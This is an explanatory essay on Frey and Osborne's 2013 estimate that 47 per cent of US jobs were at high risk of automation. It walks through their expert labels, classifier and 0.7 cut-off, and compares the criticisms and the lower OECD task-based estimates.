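# The Frey–Osborne estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs are at risk of automation: criticisms and Michael Osborne's responses

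## How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Maike Osborne (then publishing as Michael A. Osborne), both at the University of Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*, a working paper on how far computers and robots could take over existing jobs. They estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. A peer-reviewed version under the same title went online in 2016 and appeared in the 2017 volume of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The University of Oxford called the changes between the two versions minor in *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study for the national assessment of British research, though the journal abstract omits the sentence giving the 47 per cent estimate.

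Frey and Osborne asked how susceptible jobs are to "computerisation", which they defined as automation by computer-controlled equipment. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had set out economists' standard answer in 2003, arguing that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules a programmer can write down. They cited driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. By October 2010 Google had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that computers were no longer limited to routine tasks, because a machine with enough data could learn patterns that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

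Frey and Osborne estimated automatability, meaning how far existing or near-term technology could do a job, regardless of cost, law or demand. They could not check their estimates against employment records because firms had barely begun to use the technologies.

### What machines would find hard

Frey and Osborne argued that it was already largely possible to automate almost any task for which enough data existed, apart from a few engineering bottlenecks. These bottlenecks were human abilities that they thought would be hard to automate for the next decade or two. They first identified three, drawing on the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department.

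One bottleneck is perception and manipulation. Robots in 2013 could recognise simple shapes, but they struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones, or recover after dropping something. A private home was therefore harder for them than a warehouse. Design can sometimes avoid the problem. For example, Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could always locate themselves exactly.

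Creative intelligence is a bottleneck because it is hard to specify in code what makes a new joke, theory or recipe valuable when people disagree about it and change their minds. Producing something new is easy for a program. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Computers had difficulty recognising emotion in real time, and chat programs had so far failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs try to pass as human.

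Frey and Osborne put the idea into a small model of production:

Q = (S + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Output Q depends on computer capital C, susceptible labour S and non-susceptible labour N, which is work that involves a bottleneck to automation; β is a number between 0 and 1. Because S and C are added together, a firm can replace each unit of S with a unit of C, and it has more reason to do so as computing gets cheaper. Workers then move towards N. Frey and Osborne did not estimate this equation or use any number from it to calculate the 47 per cent, but it shows that they had to measure how much each occupation depends on the three bottlenecks.

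### Seventy judgements by hand

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. Researchers had already used it to estimate which jobs firms could move abroad. The economist Alan Blinder read the descriptions and gave each occupation a subjective score, while others computed a ranking mechanically from O\*NET's standard variables. Frey and Osborne saw drawbacks in both approaches. Other people often cannot replicate subjective scores, which may also be biased towards what the researcher already believes. The mechanical rankings had put lawyers and judges among the easiest occupations to offshore and data entry keyers among the hardest. Frey and Osborne decided to judge a small number of occupations by hand and use an algorithm to extend those judgements to the rest.

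The 2010 version of O\*NET covered 903 occupations. Frey and Osborne merged some to match the categories in the official employment statistics and dropped those without data. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million jobs. The excluded occupations held another 4.63 million, or 3 per cent of employment.

Frey and Osborne then labelled 70 of the 702 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers. For each one, the group read the O\*NET job description and list of tasks and answered one question: "Can the tasks of this job be sufficiently specified ..." They were therefore to assume that the necessary data existed. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all its tasks automatable, after allowing for ways of simplifying the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

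*Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the method by the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), dates the workshop to early 2013 and counts 37 occupations with a 1, which leaves 33 with a 0. Cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, paralegals and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, clergy, lawyers, fashion designers and waiters got a 0. These 70 answers are the training labels and the only direct human judgements of automatability in the estimate.

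### From labels to probabilities

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed to describe them all in comparable terms, so they chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
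| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Eight of the nine variables measure the level of an ability that an occupation requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery a high level. The ninth variable, cramped work space, measures how often the job requires working in cramped spaces.

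Each occupation is now a row of nine numbers, and 70 of the rows are labelled 1 or 0. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to learn how the numbers relate to the labels. It assigns every occupation a hidden score, f, and assumes that occupations with similar rows have similar scores. A label of 1 raises the scores of similar occupations, and a label of 0 lowers them. The formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)) converts a score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent. An occupation unlike any of the 70 ends up near 50 per cent because the classifier has no similar example to learn from. The published figure for each occupation also takes account of the uncertainty about its score.

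In ordinary logistic regression, a simpler method, each variable raises or lowers the score at a constant rate. A Gaussian process can also model curved relationships and combinations of variables, so one ability might matter only when another is high enough. According to the University of Oxford's case study, Osborne chose the Gaussian process because it makes efficient use of a small training set.

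Frey and Osborne tested the alternatives by hiding half of the labels at random, training on the other half and comparing the predictions with the hidden labels. They did this a hundred times. They measured performance with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894 and the linear model 0.827. The predictions agreed well with the hidden labels, but those labels were the group's own opinions. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody can know whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone has automated it.

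Frey and Osborne treated the labels as fallible for the same reason, and let the classifier override them. Surveyors were labelled 1 (automatable), but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.38. Waiters were labelled 0 (not automatable), but it gave them 0.94. The override for waiters matters more because the US had 2.26 million of them in 2010, about 1.6 per cent of all jobs. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) defended it by pointing to Eatsa, a restaurant chain that opened without waiters in 2016. One chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation, but it shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters.

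### One occupation on its way into the total

Retail salespersons are an example. According to a March 2013 copy of O\*NET's summary report for the occupation, they sell goods such as furniture, motor vehicles, appliances and clothing. They greet customers and find out what they want, explain how the goods work, recommend products, take payment, and call other stores for items they cannot find. The skills listed include persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness, which are all among the nine variables, so a reader might expect the job to be rated fairly safe from automation.

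The classifier gave retail salespersons a 0.92 probability of automation, ranking them 570th of 702 occupations, counting from the least automatable. Nobody had labelled this occupation by hand, so the classifier used only the nine numbers, and the list of tasks played no direct part. Those numbers measure the level of a skill but not its importance to the job, so shop assistants can score lower on persuasion than lawyers even if they spend all day persuading customers.

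Frey and Osborne defined high risk as a probability of 70 per cent or more, and they counted every job in a high-risk occupation towards the total. Retail sales work, at 0.92, is therefore counted in full. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of retail salespersons in 2010 at 4.26 million (*Occupations with the largest job growth*, Monthly Labor Review, 2012), which accounts for about three of the 47 percentage points. Weighting these jobs by their probability would have added about 3.92 million to the total instead.

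Frey and Osborne added up employment in every occupation whose probability of automation was at least 0.7 and divided it by total employment. This gave 47 per cent, or roughly 65 million of the jobs in the data. Occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, which they called medium risk, held 19 per cent of employment, and low-risk occupations, those below 0.3, held 33 per cent. The shares add up to 99 per cent because of rounding. The 47 per cent includes all 1.6 million heavy truck driver jobs, which had a probability of 0.79, but none of the 2.3 million janitor jobs, at 0.66. Averaging the probabilities would have counted part of each occupation's jobs and produced a different statistic.

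Most workers in transport, office support and production fell into the high-risk group. Many in sales, services and construction did too, which Frey and Osborne found more surprising. Management, education, healthcare and the arts were mostly low risk. Workers in the more automatable occupations had lower pay and less education.

The 47 per cent figure describes the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and leaves out any work that new technology might create. It is not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of retail salespersons to grow by 16.6 per cent between 2010 and 2020. That projection and Frey and Osborne's estimate could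 both be right, because the Bureau was projecting employment from historical staffing patterns, while Frey and Osborne were asking what machines would be able to do.

### How the number spread

Much of the public discussion left out that distinction. Even the Oxford Martin School, the Oxford research institute that hosts Frey's programme on the future of work, called the result a "startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019), a year after Osborne and Frey had written that their study "wasn't even a prediction". The journal version had 7,625 citations by August 2020. In 2015 the BBC used the estimates to build an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which had 1.3 million views on its first day.

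Researchers and governments reused the probabilities for individual occupations as well as the 47 per cent figure. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the probabilities with hourly wages. The Bank of England used the method to estimate that up to 15 million British and 80 million American jobs were at risk. The World Bank extended the analysis to developing countries and estimated that two thirds of jobs there were susceptible. Coelli and Borland list further applications to Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore, Germany, Japan and South Africa. Any mistakes in the American scores also affected the studies that reused them.

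The estimate can be criticised on three points, all of which retail sales work illustrates. First, the occupation's 0.92 probability of automation depends on 70 labels given to other occupations and on the model that extended them to retail sales. Second, because the estimate classifies whole occupations rather than individual jobs, it treats 4.26 million people who sell cars, sofas and shirts as if they all did the same work. Third, even if a machine could do everything a shop assistant does, a shop would still have to buy it and customers would have to accept it, and the 47 per cent figure does not account for whether they would.

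## Criticisms of the expert labels, the model and the threshold

Coelli and Borland examined the 2013 method stage by stage and traced most of its problems to the 70 hand labels. The closest thing to a defence is a joint reply that Osborne and Frey published in April 2018, eighteen months before Coelli and Borland's paper appeared. The reply addressed two other studies that had produced much lower totals, but several of its arguments apply to the same points.

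### The seventy labels

Frey and Osborne did not report how many people labelled the occupations or how they combined conflicting answers. Later accounts conflict. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) gives the number of experts as 70, while *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes a small group of economists and machine learning researchers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a label of 1 means that everyone agreed, that a bare majority did, or that only one or two people gave a view.

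Some of the labels are hard to reconcile with the group's own rule, which reserved a 1 for occupations whose every task a machine could do. The group gave accountants and auditors a 1, but O\*NET lists 17 tasks for them, including interviewing workers to check that a firm records its transactions properly, conferring with company officials, and recommending changes to operations. Coelli and Borland also objected that much of the work is interpretation, which economists in 2019 usually considered beyond AI's abilities. Large language models have since weakened that part of the objection. But the group was judging the state-of-the-art equipment of 2013, which could not have interviewed a company's staff about its accounts.

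A further problem was that the question told the group to assume that big data was available, even though gathering information is part of many jobs. Coelli and Borland counted 13 occupations labelled automatable that economists would class as non-routine cognitive work, such as surveyors, loan officers and market research analysts. Twelve of them score average or above on O\*NET's measure of "getting information". The assumption matters more for some occupations than others. An insurance underwriter may already receive most of the data in digital form, whereas a surveyor is paid largely to produce it.

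Coelli and Borland also suspected that technologists overrate technology, as surgeons tend to overrate their own treatments. Walsh's survey provides a partial check. In early 2017 he asked 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics specialists to judge the same 70 occupations. On average, the AI researchers put 31.1 of them at risk and the roboticists 29.0, compared with 37 in the training labels. Readers of The Conversation, a news website, averaged 36.5. The original labels were therefore closer to the judgement of interested lay people than to that of a large sample of specialists, which suggests that technical expertise itself is not the source of any bias.

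The questions in the two exercises differed slightly. Walsh asked about the next two decades rather than existing equipment, which should have raised the count, but did not tell people to assume that the data existed, which should have lowered it. Walsh also did not retrain the classifier on the new answers, so the survey does not show how far the 47 per cent would have moved. Answers still varied widely in both expert groups, with a standard deviation of about ten occupations, even though these were the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne's group had felt surest about.

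An Austrian survey found similar disagreement. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, asked 35 machine learning and industry experts whether algorithms or robots would take over the characteristic tasks of 100 common occupations to a significant degree within ten years. Fewer than half of the occupations drew agreement from at least three quarters of the experts.

Frey and Osborne argued that labelling only the confident cases reduced the risk of subjective bias. The American Action Forum replied in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this selects the jobs on which everyone agrees, and people who share a bias will agree with one another. The objection seems right. The classifier can correct for a single label that is out of line with similar occupations, but if the group overestimated how easily a whole class of work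 could be automated, the classifier will learn that mistake as a pattern.

Some researchers now ask large language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, but this does not solve the problem. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and colleagues found that the ratings vary dramatically between models. The same occupation can be rated highly vulnerable by one model and much less so by another.

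### Dexterity on the wrong side

Frey and Osborne chose finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space as signs that a job would be hard to automate. In their results, all three rise with the probability of automation.

Coelli and Borland showed this with a separate regression for each O\*NET measure across 698 occupations. The coefficient is how much higher the measure is for an occupation with an automation probability of 1 than for one with a probability of 0. It is 0.270 for finger dexterity, 0.421 for cramped work space and 1.074 for manual dexterity. The last is large, given that the 70 labelled occupations average only 1.79 on that scale. The coefficients for creative and social abilities are negative, as the theory requires. For originality, for example, the coefficient is −1.599.

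Frey and Osborne had published the pattern themselves. On a 100-point scale, manual dexterity averages 22 in their low-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk ones and 36 in high-risk ones. They concluded that progress in robotics would decide how quickly medium-risk jobs became automatable. This does not explain why the high-risk jobs need more dexterity than the low-risk ones.

Part of the explanation is probably that abilities are correlated across occupations. Sewing machine operators need skilled hands but little persuasion or originality, so dexterity can appear to raise the probability of automation when the low social and creative scores are responsible. Coelli and Borland acknowledge these correlations. They also fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the 70 labels with all nine measures included at once, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. In that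 regression, the coefficients on manual dexterity and cramped work space were negative, as they should be for bottlenecks, at −1.780 and −2.183. The separate regressions therefore overstate the inconsistency.

In the joint regression, the coefficient on finger dexterity was still positive, at 2.356, and so was the coefficient on negotiation, at 4.643. Taken literally, the second result means that occupations that require more negotiating skill are easier to automate. That is implausible, and the most likely explanation is that 70 examples are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping abilities.

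Coelli and Borland blame the labels more than the statistics, because their own simpler models, trained on the same labels, also failed to show dexterity protecting jobs across the full set of occupations. The labels support this view. Of the 11 occupations that Coelli and Borland class as routine manual work, the group labelled all but plumbers automatable, including sheet metal workers and electronic equipment assemblers. If dexterity alone can protect a job, the classifier had very few examples from which to learn this.

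One bottleneck ought to be enough to prevent automation. If a robot cannot reach the pipe, for example, a plumber's job is safe however little originality it takes. Coelli and Borland doubted whether the classifier could represent such a rule. A Gaussian process can in principle, but it would have to learn the rule from the same 70 examples. Frey and Osborne also chose their nine measures from 246 job characteristics in O\*NET, and gave no detailed reason for preferring them to, say, writing, design or complex problem-solving.

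Brandes and Wattenhofer, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, found inconsistencies using a different method. They divided each occupation's published probability among its tasks, using O\*NET's records of which tasks in different jobs are similar. They then left out one occupation at a time and predicted its probability from related tasks in the others. More than half of their predictions were within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's figures. But the probability for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 per cent to 9.1 per cent, while that for first-line supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 per cent to 83 per cent. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own figure for the managers and thought the correct figure for the supervisors was somewhere between the two. Because they started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, their method can be used to find scores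 that fit badly with the rest, but not to determine the correct ones.

### Predicting hidden opinions

Osborne and Frey defended the model on the basis of its accuracy. They argued that the training labels were the only data on automatability, so the only reasonable way to choose between models was to hide some labels and see which model predicted them better. They wrote that their non-linear model predicted hidden labels more accurately than the linear model used in a later OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*.

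Frey and Osborne's model had an AUC of 0.894, which means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about nine times in ten. If two models learn from the same labels, it is reasonable to prefer the one that reproduces them better, so the reply is sound on that narrow point.

The model's AUC of 0.894 does not support the 47 per cent estimate, because the AUC depends only on the order of the occupations. Halving every probability in the 2013 paper would leave that order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But the highest probability would now be about 0.5, so no occupation would reach the 0.7 threshold, and the share of jobs at high risk would drop from 47 per cent to zero.

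The AUC also doesn't test whether the experts' opinions were correct, because the hidden labels came from the same group, on the same occasion, as the labels used for training. If the group had wrongly believed that machines could do all clerical work, a model that reproduced this error would have scored well. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls the classifier's accuracy unclear for essentially this reason, since there is no record of which occupations really are automatable to compare its predictions with.

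The result may overstate even how well the model agrees with the group. The group labelled the occupations it found easiest to judge, and the hidden half came from these. The other 632 occupations include all those the group was less sure about, and the model may not score as well on them as on easy cases such as cashiers and surgeons.

### Waiters and Eatsa

The expert labels differ most from the model's ratings for waiters, whom only the model rated automatable. Osborne and Frey wrote that the algorithm "was proven right" when the waiterless chain Eatsa opened in 2016.

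The restaurant chain Eatsa in fact dates from 2015, according to AgFunderNews' *Eatsa is dead; long live Brightloom!*. Customers ordered quinoa bowls at a kiosk and collected them from a glass-fronted cubbyhole. There were no cashiers, but workers in the back still prepared the food, as Nation's Restaurant News reported. Eatsa closed five of its seven restaurants, in October 2017 according to the local news site Berkeleyside (2017). Six months later, Osborne and Frey cited the chain as proof without mentioning the closures. By July 2019 the company had shut the remaining two and renamed itself Brightloom, a supplier of ordering technology to other restaurants, according to Axios' *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* (2019).

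Eatsa's failure does not show that the model was wrong, because automatability is about what machines can do, and a business can fail for many other reasons. A spokeswoman quoted in Restaurant Business' *High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units* blamed the food and the difficulty of trying out new approaches across four markets. Other restaurants later adopted the technology.

Even while it was open, Eatsa was weak evidence that waiters' work could be automated. It sold one kind of quick lunch, and customers fetched their own food. This removed the need for waiters without a machine doing everything a waiter does in a restaurant with table service. Frey and Osborne did allow for simplifying tasks, so redesigning the restaurant counts as a way to automate the job under their definition, but a lunch counter does not show whether the redesign would work where customers expect to be served.

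The waiters example also fits poorly with the accuracy defence, because a test on hidden labels counts a high probability for waiters as an error. Osborne and Frey can consistently hold that the labels are mostly right and this one was a mistake, since they always treated the labels as fallible. But then the group was badly wrong about one of the 70 occupations it felt surest of, and arguing this took evidence from outside the labels. The other 69 labels need the same kind of evidence. If the waiters label was right after all, the model has wrongly added about 1.6 percentage points to the total.

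### Clustering and the cut-off

Most of the 702 probabilities lie near 0 or near 1. Frey and Osborne suggested in 2013 that this could point to two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. In the 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey attributed the clustering to the model's confidence, and said the model's success on hidden labels supported that confidence. Coelli and Borland thought the clustering was much more likely to be an artefact of fitting a logistic model to labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1.

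Both sides are partly right. A logistic model does not automatically produce extreme probabilities. If the nine measures had been unrelated to the labels, the model would have placed every occupation near 50 per cent, so the clustering reflects a real relationship between the measures and the group's opinions. But the group could answer only yes or no, and it skipped the occupations it was unsure about. The training data therefore contained no examples of half-automatable jobs, and the gap in the middle of the results is weak evidence of how technology will develop. Stephany and Lorenz found that models trained on yes-or-no outcomes give much higher estimates of the share of jobs at risk than models that allow values in between, such as the proportion of experts who answered yes.

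The clustering is also less complete than the reply implies when occupations are weighted by employment. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at risk for a range of cut-offs, using Frey and Osborne's probabilities and those from two simpler models of their own, trained on the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off for high risk | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Linear logistic model | Non-linear logistic model |
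|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the share at risk is 48.2 per cent instead of 47 because Coelli and Borland's employment data leave out the self-employed. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the share at risk. A third of employees work in occupations between those two values, where the model rates automation as more likely than not, but without high certainty.

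Small changes to the cut-off also affect the estimate. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.65 would raise the share to 52.9 per cent by adding janitors, at 0.66, and several occupations from the training set. Bus drivers, at 0.67, and light truck drivers, at 0.69, fall just short of the high-risk group, although the experts had labelled both fully automatable. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, whom the experts had labelled not automatable, are also at 0.69. Frey and Osborne gave no reason for choosing 0.7 and did not defend it in their reply, though any cut-off is arbitrary to some degree.

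At the 0.7 cut-off, both of Coelli and Borland's simpler models classified more jobs as at risk than the Gaussian process did. The choice of classifier therefore does not explain why the total is so high. The labels are a more likely explanation, since all three models were trained on the same 70 labels and more than half of those were 1, meaning automatable.

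## Occupations or tasks: why other studies found 9 and 14 per cent

Two OECD studies started from Frey and Osborne's work and reached much lower estimates. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put 9 per cent of US jobs at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk across 32 countries. Both teams kept the 70 per cent cut-off for high risk. They attributed the gap to differences in tasks between people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne had acknowledged in their original paper that their probabilities did not capture these differences.

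### From job titles to individual workers

Arntz and her co-authors, economists at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim, took their data on tasks from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. Individual workers report in it how often their work involves tasks such as selling, giving presentations, solving complex problems and working with their hands. Arntz and her colleagues converted the answers into shares of working time.

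PIAAC does not measure automatability, so they had to match its US respondents with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. But the US data identify occupations only in broad groups, which cover several of the 702 occupations each. A worker could therefore have any of several scores. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They copied each worker once for every candidate score and gave the copies equal weights that added up to 1.
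2. They regressed the scores on the workers' tasks and other characteristics, using a model that keeps its predictions between 0 and 100 per cent.
3. They predicted one score for each worker, then gave more weight to the copies whose candidate scores were closer to that prediction.
4. They repeated the regression with the new weights until the weights stopped changing.

Finally, they counted the workers with a predicted score of at least 70 per cent. In the US this was 9 per cent, and the median score was 35 per cent. They then applied the US equation to workers in 20 other countries. The share at high risk ranged from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Austria, Germany and Spain. The mix of industries and occupations explained little of the difference between most countries and the US. People in the same kind of job reported different tasks.

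The same three economists, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, later found in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) that the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38 to 9 per cent when they allowed for differences within occupations and held everything else constant. An article from the think tank Policy Network suggested that workers specialise in hard-to-automate niches within their profession. The 38 per cent figure is still nine points below Frey and Osborne's, so differences in data or method must account for part of the original gap.

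### Bookkeepers and shop assistants

Arntz and colleagues illustrated their argument with two occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne put retail salespersons at 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them work with neither. The 24 and 4 per cent figures come from a different survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, which uses more detailed occupation codes.

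Bookkeepers do differ from one another, since about a quarter work neither in groups nor face to face. But if 96 per cent of shop assistants work in one of these ways, they hardly differ in the respect that Arntz and colleagues consider protective. The retail example is therefore an objection to the score of 92 per cent, and to the labels and model behind it, but does little to show that people in the occupation face different risks.

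Contact with customers does not necessarily make a job hard to automate either. In Arntz and colleagues' own regression, workers who spend more time selling have higher predicted automatability, other things being equal, while those who spend more time influencing people or giving presentations have lower predicted automatability.

### The second OECD estimate

Nedelkoska and Quintini avoided much of the matching problem by using the Canadian PIAAC sample, which has detailed occupation codes. They estimated how the bottlenecks related to automatability among Canadian workers in the 70 hand-labelled occupations, then applied that relationship to other occupations and countries. The 14 per cent at high risk were more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). A further 32 per cent of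 jobs had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 per cent.

The 14 per cent is an average across countries, whose figures range from 6 per cent in Norway to 33 per cent in Slovakia. The same study's figure for the US alone was 10 per cent, as Stephany and Lorenz report. This US figure is the one to compare with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, and it is almost the same as Arntz and colleagues' 9 per cent.

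### The joint reply

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey objected that the 2016 study relied on the characteristics of workers and firms rather than mainly on tasks. They wrote that, by its logic, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

The description of the inputs is only partly accurate. Arntz and colleagues list 43 variables, of which 26 are tasks, but the others include sex, age, education and income. Education has a substantial effect. Suppose a male taxi driver who left school without an upper-secondary qualification scores 70 per cent. On the logistic scale usual for this type of model, an otherwise identical female driver with a university degree would score about 58 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the degree, and sex accounts for less than one point.

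Osborne and Frey were right to object to using workers' degrees to estimate whether a job can be automated, because a self-driving car works equally well whatever the driver it replaces studied. Education might, however, stand in for complex work that the survey questions miss, which would be a reason to include it.

They also suggested that leaving out demographic variables might explain why the later study's total was higher. But 9 and 14 per cent are averages for different sets of countries. In the US, where the two studies can be compared directly, their totals differ by one percentage point. The demographic variables therefore explain very little of the gap between either study and 47 per cent.

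Osborne and Frey argued that variation within occupations probably plays a minor role, because taxi drivers and cashiers do essentially the same work everywhere. They found it hard to believe that differences among truck drivers, or among workers in any other occupation, could explain a gap as large as that between 14 and 47 per cent.

They gave no data for this, and their examples are occupations that consist largely of one activity. Arntz and colleagues could cite a 2013 study by the economist David Autor and the sociologist Michael Handel, which found that tasks differ markedly among workers in the same occupation. But such differences matter only if they affect what a machine can take over. Two truck drivers may spend different amounts of time on paperwork and still be equally exposed to self-driving trucks.

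Osborne and Frey asked the OECD to publish its results by occupation because two or three large occupations might largely determine the total. ZEW now provides downloadable US results by occupation on its page for Arntz and colleagues' 2017 article.

Osborne and Frey had a better argument about task simplification. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. PIAAC records how firms organised work before they had the new machines. Some of the variety that protects workers in the data could disappear once a firm redesigns the job, so a model fitted to existing tasks may underestimate how much could technically be automated. However, tractors still needed drivers, and the example does not show how often firms can eliminate every hard-to-automate task by simplifying the work.

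Finally, Osborne and Frey pointed out that the median job in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study had a 48 per cent probability of automation. The low headline figure leaves out a large middle group, since 46 per cent of jobs scored above 50 per cent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities put 64 per cent of US employees above that level. The gap between the two studies is much narrower at a cut-off of 50 per cent than at 70 per cent, although they do not cover the same countries.

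A score of 48 per cent means that the model gave roughly even odds that the experts would have called the job automatable, not that machines could do about half of a typical job. A model that learned nothing from the tasks would also give jobs scores near the middle.

### How averaging lowers the total

In a footnote, Coelli and Borland argued that the gap between 47 and 9 per cent is mainly due to limits in the PIAAC data and has little to do with variation within occupations. The data sort workers into only 39 broad groups and cover a fixed set of tasks, so, they said, a model cannot properly separate the risky occupations in a group from the safe ones. They cited their own unpublished study of Australian jobs for this but gave no figures in the footnote.

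Suppose, for example, that a broad group contains two occupations of equal size. Within each occupation everyone does exactly the same work, so everyone in one scores 0.95 for automation risk and everyone in the other scores 0.05. Half the group is therefore at high risk. If the survey records only the broad group, and nothing else that distinguishes the two occupations, the best prediction for every worker is the average, 0.5. The high-risk share then falls from 50 per cent to zero, even though the work does not vary within either occupation.

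Questions that only partly distinguish the occupations may still leave everyone's prediction below 0.7. For example, if they recovered 40 per cent of the difference between the two scores, the predictions would be 0.68 and 0.32.

Arntz and colleagues meant their reweighting to help with this, but the formula they give changes the weights only slightly. It applies the standard normal curve to the distance between each candidate score and the worker's predicted score. Unless they rescaled the distances first, a worker predicted at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 would get a weight of 54 per cent on a candidate score of 0.95 and 46 per cent on one of 0.05.

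But the broad groups cannot be the whole explanation, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used detailed codes and still arrived at 10 per cent for the US. In *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, Pouliakas (2018) used a different survey with highly detailed job descriptions and put 14 per cent of EU workers at high risk. The limited set of questions is harder to rule out as a cause. For example, none of the 26 tasks in Arntz and colleagues' regression covers caring for others or artistic work, although Frey and Osborne used both to measure bottlenecks.

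Stephany and Lorenz compared the explanations more directly in a 2023 version of their study, written with Jan Kluge. Using Austrian data, they changed the model and the task data separately. They linked their own experts' answers to German PIAAC respondents, whose occupations are coded in detail, and used the resulting equations to score Austrian workers. The table shows the share of workers at high risk under five set-ups.

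| What the model learned from | Task data | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels on which at least 90% of experts agreed | Individual workers | 57% |
| Yes-or-no labels on which at least 75% agreed | Individual workers | 45% |
| Yes-or-no labels on which at least 50% agreed | Individual workers | 24% |
| Proportion of experts answering yes | Median for each occupation | 20% |
| Proportion of experts answering yes | Individual workers | 12% |

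Using each worker's own tasks instead of the occupation's median reduced the share of jobs at risk from 20 to 12 per cent, so variation within occupations matters. But the share fell much more, from 45 to 12 per cent, when Stephany and Lorenz kept the individual task data and replaced the yes-or-no labels with the proportion of experts answering yes.

Much of that larger fall seems to depend on which occupations were used to train the model. Lowering the required agreement among the experts from 75 to 50 per cent adds occupations that divided them, and this alone cuts the share from 45 to 24 per cent. Frey and Osborne had also trained their model only on occupations that their group felt sure about.

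Stephany and Lorenz considered the lower totals more plausible because the predictions of the model using proportions had a correlation of 0.68 with answers not used to train it, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes-or-no model. The two models predicted different things, so the comparison is rough. The Austrian results cannot show exactly how much of the American gap comes from the model, but they make it unlikely that differences between workers with the same job title explain most of it.

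### The same seventy labels

The 9 and 14 per cent figures both rely on Frey and Osborne's view of what machines can do, so they are not independent checks on it. Arntz and colleagues used the published probabilities, which depend on the 70 labels from 2013, and Nedelkoska and Quintini used the labels themselves. If the experts were wrong about accountants, for example, both studies contain the same error. The lower totals therefore do not show that the experts were too optimistic about technology.

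Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes (2015) studied Germany without using the labels. Stephany and Lorenz report that Dengler and Matthes took each occupation's characteristic tasks from a German database and calculated what share were routine. The study put 15 per cent of German workers at high risk, close to Arntz and colleagues' 12 per cent for Germany. But Frey and Osborne started from the premise that machines could now do more than routine tasks, so counting only routine tasks as automatable would be expected to give a lower total.

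### Osborne's move to tasks

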